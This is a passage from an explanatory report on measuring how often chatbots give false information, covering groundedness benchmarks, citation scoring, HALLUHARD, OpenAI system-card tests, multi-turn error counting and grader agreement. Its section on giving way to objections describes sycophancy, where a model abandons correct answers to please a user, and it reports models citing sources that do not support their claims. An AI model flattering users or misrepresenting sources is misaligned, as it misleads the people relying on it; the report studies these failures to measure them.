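Knowing facts and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities. o3 answered almost twice as many questions from memory as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about half as many of its document-based answers passed. Gemini 3 Pro had the best FACTS Score, 68.8, yet kept to documents less well than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The FACTS Score would therefore mislead a company choosing a model for a document-based bot.

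As with other all-or-nothing scores, the share of individual claims that pass is much higher than the score. If each answer made ten independent claims, a score of 74.2% would mean that about 97% of claims were supported (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

Scores fell by about 14 or 15 points after the graders changed. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, against 74.2% and 69.9% in the table. The model versions may differ slightly, but the prompts are the same, so stricter grading probably explains most of the drop. Scores from the two benchmark versions don't belong on the same trend line.

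Even the new graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, make many mistakes. The suite's developers compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 17% of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed about a third and wrongly failed 27%. These errors partly cancel out in an average, but a pass from either grader is weak evidence that a particular answer is grounded. In the first version, models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than those of other models, which is why FACTS uses more than one grader. The second version uses only Google and OpenAI graders, which may slightly disadvantage Claude, though a bias of that size wouldn't explain why Claude scored 12 points below first place.

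### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. Each model receives an article and must summarise it in at most a fifth of its length, without using outside knowledge. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then gives the summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard reports two main figures:

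hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ summaries written

answer rate = summaries written ÷ articles

The answer rate is needed because refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. If a model summarises all 1,000 articles in a test and 100 summaries fail, its hallucination rate is 10%. If it refuses the 200 hardest and 60 of the other 800 summaries fail, its hallucination rate falls to 7.5%, but its answer rate is only 80%. Vectara limited its chart of the best 25 models to those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

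By late 2025 the leading models had become hard to tell apart on the original 1,000 articles, so Vectara replaced those articles with more than 7,700 others, including technical manuals and documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Measured hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate in the launch results, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Models failed more often on long or complex articles.

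A model that is better at reasoning may add inferences that the article doesn't contain. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so this could explain part of the ranking. The small model's success also doesn't show that its summaries are more useful, because Vectara publishes their average length but no score for whether they cover the main points.

The results are also hard for outsiders to verify because the articles are private and the version of HHEM used for grading is a commercial product, which Vectara recommends to readers who want fewer hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues, who work on the company's leaderboard, cite the limits of current detection methods as their reason for developing FaithJudge, a language-model grader that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

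FACTS and Vectara's leaderboard give very different failure rates for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS and 13.6% on Vectara's. FACTS requires longer and more varied answers, also counts an answer as a failure if it doesn't address the request, and uses different graders. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often a company's own bot will fail, because the bot's documents and questions will differ from those in both tests.

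### Citation recall and citation precision

Some bots link each sentence to a source. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in 2023, scores these links on citation recall and citation precision. It calculates both scores with an entailment model, whereas Liu, Zhang and Liang obtained them from human judges. A sentence counts towards recall if its cited pages together fully support it. A citation counts towards precision if its page supports the sentence by itself, or if removing it means the other cited pages no longer support the sentence.

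Suppose the rail bot writes three sentences with four citations:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can get a refund on a standard single until departure. | refund rules | yes |
| The company deducts £5 and pays the rest within 14 days. | list of fees; payment terms | yes, but only together |
| You can claim compensation for a delay within 90 days. | luggage rules | no |

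citation recall = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%

citation precision = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

If the bot also attached the luggage rules to the first sentence, recall would stay at 67% because the refund rules still support that sentence, but precision would fall to 3 of 5, or 60%. If it instead removed the citation from the third sentence, precision would rise to 100% even though the answer would be no better supported, so the two scores are best reported together.

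The third sentence is true, so the low recall comes from a bad link, not a false statement. A passenger who wanted to check the deadline would still have to find the right page themselves. Bad links were common in ALCE, where even the best systems' answers to a set of open-ended questions from Reddit lacked complete citation support half the time. Those systems date from 2023, but when Fan and colleagues ran HALLUHARD on newer models, they still found many citations to real pages that didn't contain the claim.

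### Finding where an answer went wrong

Groundedness becomes most useful when the evaluator combines it with two other scores. Factuality compares the answer with the current rules. The retrieval hit rate is the share of questions for which the search program finds the page that staff have marked as the right one:

hit rate = questions for which the bot retrieves the marked page ÷ questions that have a marked page

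Suppose the passenger asks whether a standard single is refundable after departure, and the bot wrongly answers "Yes, within 90 days." This could happen at four different stages:

| What went wrong | Hit rate | Groundedness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found a partner railway's rules, which allow refunds for 90 days. | falls | unchanged | falls |
| The bot had the right page but misread the deadline for delay compensation. | unchanged | falls | falls |
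| The bot had the refund page, but in last year's version. | unchanged | unchanged | falls |
| No document covers refunds, and the bot guessed. | question not counted | falls | falls |

Failures at each stage leave a different pattern and need a different repair. In the first case, the company might improve its search program, and in the second, it might change the model or its instructions. In the third, it has to replace the document, since a better model would still repeat the old rule. In the fourth, it should write the missing page and meanwhile train or instruct the bot to decline to answer.

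The patterns depend on how the evaluator sets up the scores. The hit rate doesn't detect that a page is outdated because it checks only which page the bot found. The RAGAS toolkit's context recall score avoids this by measuring how much of a correct reference answer the retrieved passages support. If the reference answer is current, context recall falls for the partner's rules, the outdated page and the missing page, and stays high only when the bot misread a good page. A strict grader who noticed that the first page belonged to another railway would also mark the answer as ungrounded. The bot should therefore store each document's name, owner and date along with its text.

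Most benchmarks, including FACTS Grounding, use requests that the document can answer, so evaluators need separate questions to test what a bot does when the relevant page is missing. If the rail bot replies that it can't find the rule, it makes no false claim and none of the three scores falls. An evaluator can add questions that the documents don't answer and count how often the bot declines.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested models in this way with 204 questions about a figure that was absent from a long document. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, avoided inventing evidence every time, GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Good models can therefore nearly eliminate this error when given the whole document. The rail bot's task is harder because it receives only a few passages, which don't show whether the rule is missing or the search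 failed to find it.

### Obedience and truth

A serious objection to all these scores is that they measure how closely an answer follows a text more than whether it is true. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues specify that the model must not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. A model that repeats a mistake in a medical leaflet therefore scores higher than one that corrects it. Training for a high score could make a model less likely to question a bad source, and Ahmed and colleagues have already shown that models readily adopt outdated guidance.

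For company rules, however, the text determines what is true. A refund deadline exists only because the rules set it, so a claim that follows from those rules is true. A company therefore has good reason to want a bot that keeps to the supplied text.

This reply is convincing only for rules that are in force and take precedence over any others. Many of a bot's claims aren't about rules, such as a claim that the 10:15 was late yesterday or that the bot has issued a refund. Checking those claims requires train records and the booking system, because no policy document can establish whether they are true.

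An evaluator can estimate how much the documents matter by checking them separately. Suppose the documents support 95% of a bot's claims, and an audit finds that 4% of those supported claims rest on outdated or overruled pages. Then

0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%

of all claims are both supported and true. The 5% without support may be true or false, so the full share of true claims lies between 91.2% and 96.2%. Nearly 4% of the bot's claims are false in a way that no groundedness score can detect. They may come from only a handful of pages, in which case correcting those pages would remove them all without any change to the bot.

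## Measuring errors in real and multi-turn conversations

Most of the tests described so far use prompts that an evaluator chose and grade one answer to each. Customers ask different questions and often follow them up. To estimate how often a chatbot misinforms its users, an evaluator has to decide which conversations to grade and how to count errors across a whole conversation.

### How the sample determines what a rate means

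Suppose the rail company's chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a week and gives one answer in each. Of these, 900 are about routine matters, and the bot gets 18 of them wrong. The other 100 are about difficult matters, such as missed connections, and it gets 40 of those wrong. Customers flag 25 answers as false and are right about 15 of them. The bot's error rate depends on which conversations the company grades:

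| Conversations graded | Wrong answers | Error rate | Main use of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, or a large random sample | 58 of 1,000 | 5.8% | estimating how often customers get a wrong answer |
| Difficult ones only | 40 of 100 | 40% | comparing versions of the bot where they are likely to fail |
| Flagged ones only | 15 of 25 | 60% | finding errors and checking whether a new version repeats them |

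Only the 5.8% error rate describes ordinary use. But a random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about 12 wrong answers, too few to compare two versions of the bot reliably. Developers therefore favor difficult tests, which produce more errors for the same grading effort. Improvements on such tests can look larger than they are in practice. If a new version halved the errors in difficult conversations and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall from 5.8% to 3.8%, a reduction of about a third.

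Published rates for gpt-5-thinking vary even more widely:

| Test | Web search | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | on | a claim with a minor or major error | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA | off | a question answered wrongly | 40% |
| HALLUHARD | off | a claim without support from its cited source or, in coding, an answer with invented code | 64.8% |

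The choice of questions explains only part of this range, because the tests also differ in what they count and whether the model can search. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA with web search. At most 4.9% of its answers were therefore wrong, which is close to the rate on ordinary prompts even though SimpleQA's questions are hard.

### OpenAI's test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

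For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A grading model, which could also search, identified major and minor factual errors in the answers. This table adds the number of wrong claims per answer to the figures given earlier. The new column follows from OpenAI's published rates, if the claim-level rate pools all the claims:

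| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |

gpt-5-thinking did not get its low error rate mainly by writing less. Compared with o3, it made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer but gave only half a correct claim less. For gpt-5-main, the improvement over GPT-4o came with a larger loss, of almost one correct claim per answer.

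gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three answers on average, yet fewer than one answer in 20 had a major error. Most of the errors must therefore have been minor, or several must have fallen in the same answer. The card doesn't give the share of answers with an error of any size. If errors were independent, it would be about 29% for gpt-5-thinking. A company whose customers act on small details, such as a £5 fee, would need that figure more than the 4.8%.

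This is still one of the more useful published measurements, because it is based on what people actually ask. Its main weakness is the grader, which agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI's staff found that the grader tended to be right when the two disagreed about an error. The card also gives no sample size or margins of error for the test. ChatGPT's users ask about everything from cooking to tax, so the rates are representative of ChatGPT but not of a chatbot on a rail company's help page.

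### Tests on conversations that users flagged

A year later OpenAI used a very different sample. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It removed identifying details, tested newer models on the same conversations and reported two rates:

any-error rate = new answers with at least one factual error ÷ all new answers

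repeat rate = new answers that repeat the flagged error ÷ all new answers

Suppose a passenger flagged the rail bot's promise of a refund within 90 days of departure. A new version might say that refunds end at departure but give the fee as £10 instead of £5. That answer doesn't repeat the flagged error, but it still counts towards the any-error rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. It probably made many errors that nobody had flagged, because a model that fixed the flagged errors and made no others would have improved on both rates by a similar amount.

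A test of this kind tends to favour new models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of all questions, but on different ones. If an evaluator builds a test from the first model's flagged errors, the first model will fail often and the second rarely, although they are equally accurate overall. Chance adds to the effect. If the old rail bot promises the false refund in half of its replies to the same question, customers will flag only the conversations in which it did so. Rerunning the bot on those conversations would produce the error only half the time, so an unchanged bot would seem to have improved. The company can allow for chance by running the old version again alongside the new one, but it needs a fresh random sample to remove the bias in the choice of questions.

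The same two rates appear in the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was greatest when the model had very little time to reason. OpenAI expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

### Replaying a sample of ordinary conversations

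The GPT-5.6 card also includes a test on ordinary conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a uniform random sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. A grading model then labelled the new replies for several kinds of bad behaviour, including fabricated facts. The sample represents most but not all of ChatGPT's use, because OpenAI excluded conversations that contained more than text and those from users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models.

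OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as "very low", though it adds that the grader is less precise for this category. This is consistent with the high error rates expected on flagged conversations, because the samples differ and fabricated facts are probably a narrower category than factual errors in general.

OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies and comparing the results with the originals. For the group of behaviours that included fabricated facts, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 100 cases per 100,000 replies could easily mean a real rate of 67 or 150. That is accurate enough to tell a rare fault from a common one, but not to detect a small improvement.

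### A published rate without a description

A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The announcement also describes an evaluation of false statements that a model makes about its own capabilities, and says Astra makes them three times less often. The table probably refers to this evaluation, since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2. If so, the 4.2% measures statements such as "I can send that email for you" from a model without access to email, rather than errors about the world.

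The figures also changed on the day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and by the next evening both had returned to their original values. With the lower figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was almost five times Astra's. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and versions of a model. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits the number of test items.

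Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult questions answered from memory. These rates are percentages of the replies that were not fully correct, rather than of all replies. The published hallucination rates for Astra are 2%, 4.2% and 51%, and none of them is an estimate of how often its users receive false information.

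### HALLUHARD

HALLUHARD, the test that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, consists of conversations written to be difficult. Each starts from one of 950 questions:

| Field | Questions | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | mostly an existing set of legal questions, plus 50 modelled on past California bar exams |
| Research | 250 | abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30 |
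| Medicine | 250 | public clinical guidelines from before 2023 |
| Coding | 200 | requests for code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir |

The model under test answers the question. Another language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Outside coding, every message includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues graded 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding. They drew up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 per field.

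For each claim, the checker asks whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. It searches in up to five rounds, opening full documents where necessary, and stops once it has enough evidence. A claim fails if either the reference or the content fails:

hallucination rate = claims with a wrong reference or unsupported content ÷ all checkable claims

In one example, a model's response includes the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The reference is real and its details are correct, but the claim about the benchmark's content is wrong because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

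In coding, the checker reads the whole answer and fails it if it installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something nonexistent or calls an invented function. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
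| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

These rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, which few customers would ask it to do. The grading is also strict. In law, a single wrong detail in a citation, such as the year or page number, makes the reference fail, and a source that supports only part of a claim doesn't count. A true statement about a court case can fail for either reason. The average is also hard to interpret because it combines the share of claims that failed in three fields with the share of whole answers that failed in coding.

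Within one model family, larger and newer models had lower error rates. With little or no reasoning, the average was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. In law, reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.2's error rate from 46.4% to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting. The rate did not fall steadily with more reasoning. It was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Models that reasoned more also wrote more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

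Search nearly eliminated invented references but was much less effective against misreported ones. For research questions, Fan and colleagues give the share of claims with a wrong reference. Subtracting it from the total rate leaves the claims that cite a real work which doesn't support them:

| Model, research questions | Wrong reference | Real reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
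| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, almost all of the gain came from better references. Its links led to real papers, but almost half of its claims still lacked support in them. This is worse for users than a dead link because they have to read the paper to notice it.

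Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of many research papers. Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages and GPT cited more papers, which may explain much of the difference between them. Comparing how well the two models read their sources would require giving both the same documents.

In a smaller experiment on when models guess, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. A question about a nonexistent "Platinum Saver" ticket would therefore be a weak test of the rail company's bot, which is more likely to guess when asked about a rare ticket that the company really sells.

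### Building on an earlier mistake

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again before each reply, including its own earlier answers. Suppose the rail bot tells a passenger that a standard single is valid on any train that day, when it is valid only on the train booked. The passenger then asks whether it matters if they miss the 10:15, and the bot replies that they can take the 10:45, which follows from its first answer but is also false.

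In HALLUHARD, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models continuing from their own mistakes. They counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions appeared again later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Most of the other models tested repeated less than 10%.

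This modestly supports the explanation. Most wrong references did not return, so repeating them can't account for much of a later answer's errors. A model that misremembers a paper might also cite it wrongly again even without seeing its earlier answer. The later questions may also have been harder. In law, the simulated user is instructed to ask specific follow-ups focused on precedents, cases or principles, and a question about a particular precedent is harder to answer safely in general terms.

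In coding, the error rate fell over the conversation. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function or handling a special case, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent code. Whether errors increase therefore depends on what the user asks for at each stage as well as on the conversation's length.

An evaluator can separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the question by asking the same question with and without the conversation history. *TurnWise* (2026) uses this design to compare a model's reply within a conversation with a strong model's reply to an equivalent single prompt, and finds that even GPT-5 Chat can do worse in conversation. It compares the replies on overall quality rather than accuracy, but a company could grade factuality the same way.

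For the missed train, the rail company could put the question to the bot in three settings:

| Setting | What it measures |
|---|---|
| After the bot's false answer about validity | the error rate with the mistake in the history |
| After a corrected version of that answer | the error rate with a sound history |
| In a new conversation that restates the passenger's details | the error rate without any history |

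If the bot is wrong far more often after the false answer than after the corrected one, the earlier mistake is causing the later errors. If it does equally badly in all three settings, the errors come from the question itself.

The source of the conversation history also affects what a test can detect. When OpenAI has a new model rewrite only the last reply of an old conversation, every model gets the same history, which makes the comparison fair. But the earlier replies came from another model, so the test can't show how often the new model's own errors would lead it to make more. HALLUHARD uses a simulated user instead, so each model continues from its own earlier answers. However, each model then gets different follow-up questions, and the simulated user may be more patient and better informed than real customers.

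### Giving way when the user objects

Some errors appear only when a customer disagrees. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a passenger that a standard single ticket isn't refundable after departure, and the passenger replies that a member of staff promised 90 days to claim a refund. If the chatbot then apologises and confirms the 90 days, a test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded the chatbot as accurate.

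ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes an experiment on seven language models in which answers that looked reliable in a single exchange could become unstable after a user repeated a false claim. This is a reason to test models with more than one objection, because a model that keeps its answer after the first may change it after the third.

An evaluator also has to check that the bot accepts corrections when it really is wrong. This takes two rates:

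yielding rate = correct answers that the bot abandons after a false objection ÷ correct answers challenged

correction rate = wrong answers that the bot corrects after a true objection ÷ wrong answers challenged

A good bot has a low yielding rate and a high correction rate. A bot that agrees with every objection scores 100% on both, and one that never changes its answer scores 0% on both. The yielding rate also depends on how many times testers object. Suppose they challenge 100 correct answers, and the bot abandons 10 after one objection and another 15 when the tester repeats it. The yielding rate is 10% with one objection and 25% with two, so the number of objections should be reported with the rate.

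These tests measure how the bot responds when challenged, but the company can learn how often customers challenge it only from real conversations. If customers wrongly dispute 4% of the bot's correct answers and it switches to a false answer in a quarter of those cases, 1% of its correct answers are replaced by false ones.

Giving way is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that could provoke it and in real use. On the fixed set, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 compared with GPT-4o's 0.145, a reduction of 64%. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. In this case the fixed set predicted the relative improvement in real use fairly well, though its scores were no basis for estimating how common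 sycophancy was in real use. Sycophancy also includes flattery, so a lower score doesn't establish that a model holds on to correct facts.

### Losing earlier details

A bot can also give an answer that is true in general but wrong for the person asking. A passenger might mention at the start of a conversation that they have the cheapest type of ticket, which can't be refunded, and ask about refunds ten messages later. If the bot replies that tickets are refundable until departure, it has given the standard rule and ignored what the passenger told it. A grader who sees only the last question and answer would probably mark the reply correct.

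Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions many systems replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. The model can then no longer use any detail the summary leaves out. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI acknowledges this problem in long programming sessions and introduces notes and a searchable record of earlier text to address it.

Models can also overlook details that are still in their context. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a very long artificial conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce its reply to one of them. With eight such requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. At half that length, they scored 91.5% and 100%. A refund conversation is thousands of times shorter, so these scores are of little use for judging ordinary customer service.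 They are more relevant to assistants that keep one conversation going for months.

To test a customer-service bot, an airline can state a detail about a passenger's ticket in the first message, add zero, five or ten unrelated questions, and then ask something whose answer depends on that detail. It can then compare the error rates for the three lengths. The answer key has to contain the correct answer for that passenger's ticket, and the grader has to see the whole conversation.

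### Counting errors by conversation

A passenger who gets nine right answers and one wrong one may still miss a train. Evaluators can reflect this with dialogue-level aggregation, which combines the grades of all the answers in a conversation into one result. The most common rule is that one wrong answer makes the conversation count as wrong:

conversation-level error rate = conversations with at least one wrong answer ÷ all conversations

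If errors were independent, the earlier formula for claims in an answer, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, would also hold for *n* answers in a conversation. With a 5% chance of error per answer, it gives:

| Answers in the conversation | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If errors were independent, a bot that answers 95% of questions correctly would give at least one wrong answer to about two in five customers who ask it ten questions. The calculation is a useful warning, but real errors aren't independent, because an early mistake can cause later ones and some conversations are harder than others throughout.

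Suppose 90% of conversations are easy, with a 1% chance of error per answer, and 10% are hard, with a 41% chance. The average per answer is still 5%. Over ten answers, about 10% of the easy conversations and nearly all the hard ones contain an error, so the overall rate is

0.90 × 0.096 + 0.10 × 0.995 = 18.6%

which is less than half of 40%. The same number of wrong answers falls on fewer customers, each of whom gets several.

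If errors are not assumed to be independent, an average error rate of 5% in ten-answer conversations means that anywhere from 5% to 50% of conversations contain an error. The figure is 5% if every answer in the affected conversations is wrong, and 50% if no conversation contains more than one wrong answer. In the HALLUHARD coding results, Claude Opus 4.5 without search failed in 25.7% of its answers. With three answers per conversation, between 26% and 77% of its coding conversations contained a failure. To measure the conversation-level rate, an evaluator has to grade every answer in each conversation and count the conversations that contain an error.

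Conversation length also complicates the count. A customer may leave after one good answer, or keep asking because the first answer made no sense. Long conversations can therefore contain more errors per answer even if length itself doesn't cause errors. A company that grades only completed ten-message conversations would miss everyone who believed a false first answer and left. It is better to sample all conversations at random and report results separately for short and long ones.

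The any-error rule also treats a corrected mistake like one that stands. If the bot promises a refund, then checks the rules and withdraws the promise in its next message, the passenger leaves with the right information. A second rate can capture this:

uncorrected error rate = conversations that end with a false claim still standing ÷ all conversations

Graders also need a rule for repeated errors. If the bot gives the 90-day deadline in three separate answers, the answer-level rate counts three errors, although all three are the same false claim. Graders can record this as one distinct error with two repeats, which also shows how many chances the bot had to correct it.

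## Checking the graders and estimating the true error rate

A measured error rate is the share of answers that a grader marked wrong. Graders, whether people or language models, miss some errors and reject some true statements. An evaluator therefore has to test the grader as well as the chatbot, and adjust the error rate for the grader's mistakes.

### Journalists as graders

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a large test with expert graders, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's news where possible. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?"

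271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, using five criteria: accuracy (including direct quotes), sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain), and context. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy problem was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

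The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some size in 81%. Much of the 45% did not involve false statements, although Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) carried the headline that AI "misrepresents news content 45% of the time". The largest category was sourcing, with significant issues in 31% of answers. It includes answers that gave no direct source, so an accurate answer without links could count. Significant accuracy issues appeared in 20% of answers, and significant issues with missing context in 14%.

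The counts in the study's appendix show how much the choice of criterion matters:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest share of answers with a significant factual error. It misquoted sources more often than the others, with significant problems in 59 answers compared with 8 to 33.

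The journalists knew the subject and worked from written definitions and examples, and project teams checked every significant issue for evidence. The appendix doesn't describe a similar check of the answers that journalists had passed, so the review could remove false alarms but would find few missed errors. It also doesn't report how often two journalists would have given an answer the same rating. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their news. Hiding the assistants' names helps keep the comparison between them fair, but the broadcasters' interest could still affect the overall error rate.

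The BBC's graders had tested the same assistants once before, and the share of answers in which they found a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cites the 2025 figures. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from a different test, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. That test used other questions and criteria, so it can't show whether the 45% has fallen.

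### Marking each error

A rating such as "some issues" doesn't record what was wrong or how many errors there were. Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, later joined by Barkavi Sundararajan, developed a protocol in which people who know the subject mark each error in a text. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Reiter (2023) explains that annotators look for statements that are false in the real world, so the protocol measures factuality rather than groundedness.

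Annotators also give each error a type. Applied to the rail company's chatbot, the main types might look like this:

| Type | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | "The refund fee is £10." | The fee is £5. |
| Incorrect name | "Our refund office is in Leeds." | The office is in York. |
| Incorrect word | "You have to post the form." | Passengers submit it online. |
| Context error | "Many passengers have received refunds after departure." | This is true only of passengers whose trains the company cancelled. |
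| Not checkable | "Most passengers find the process quick." | The annotator has no way to find out. |

A sixth type covers everything else. The context category catches errors that claim-by-claim checking tends to pass.

Reiter recommends three annotators per text and a majority verdict. If each annotator independently misses 20% of errors, the majority will miss only about 10%. If each independently marks 5% of correct statements as errors, the majority will wrongly mark less than 1%. A majority verdict doesn't help when all three make the same mistake, for example because they all learned last year's fares.

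Paying three annotators to check a 300-word text could cost $30. At that price, checking 200 chatbot replies of 60 words each would cost about $1,200. Reiter therefore suggests using the protocol mainly to test cheaper methods. In a 2021 competition that tested such methods, the automatic ones found most of the wrong names and numbers but struggled with more complex errors, especially those of context. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a company can still use the error types to see which kinds of mistake its grader misses.

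The protocol also works on texts written by people. When Reiter and colleagues tried it on sports reports, they found a surprising number of errors, though fewer than in the computer-generated ones. A company can use such a baseline to compare a chatbot with its human staff.

### Agreement between graders

Two graders should mark at least some of the same answers separately, so that the evaluator can see how far the result depends on who did the grading. Suppose two of the rail company's fare specialists each grade 200 answers:

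| | Second grader: wrong | Second grader: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: wrong** | 4 | 6 |
| **First grader: correct** | 6 | 184 |

The graders agree on 188 answers, or 94%, but most of these are easy, correct answers. Of the 16 answers that at least one grader marked wrong, they agree on only four.

A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

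kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader marked 5% of answers as wrong. If they had picked those answers at random, they would have agreed on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of all answers. They actually agreed on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

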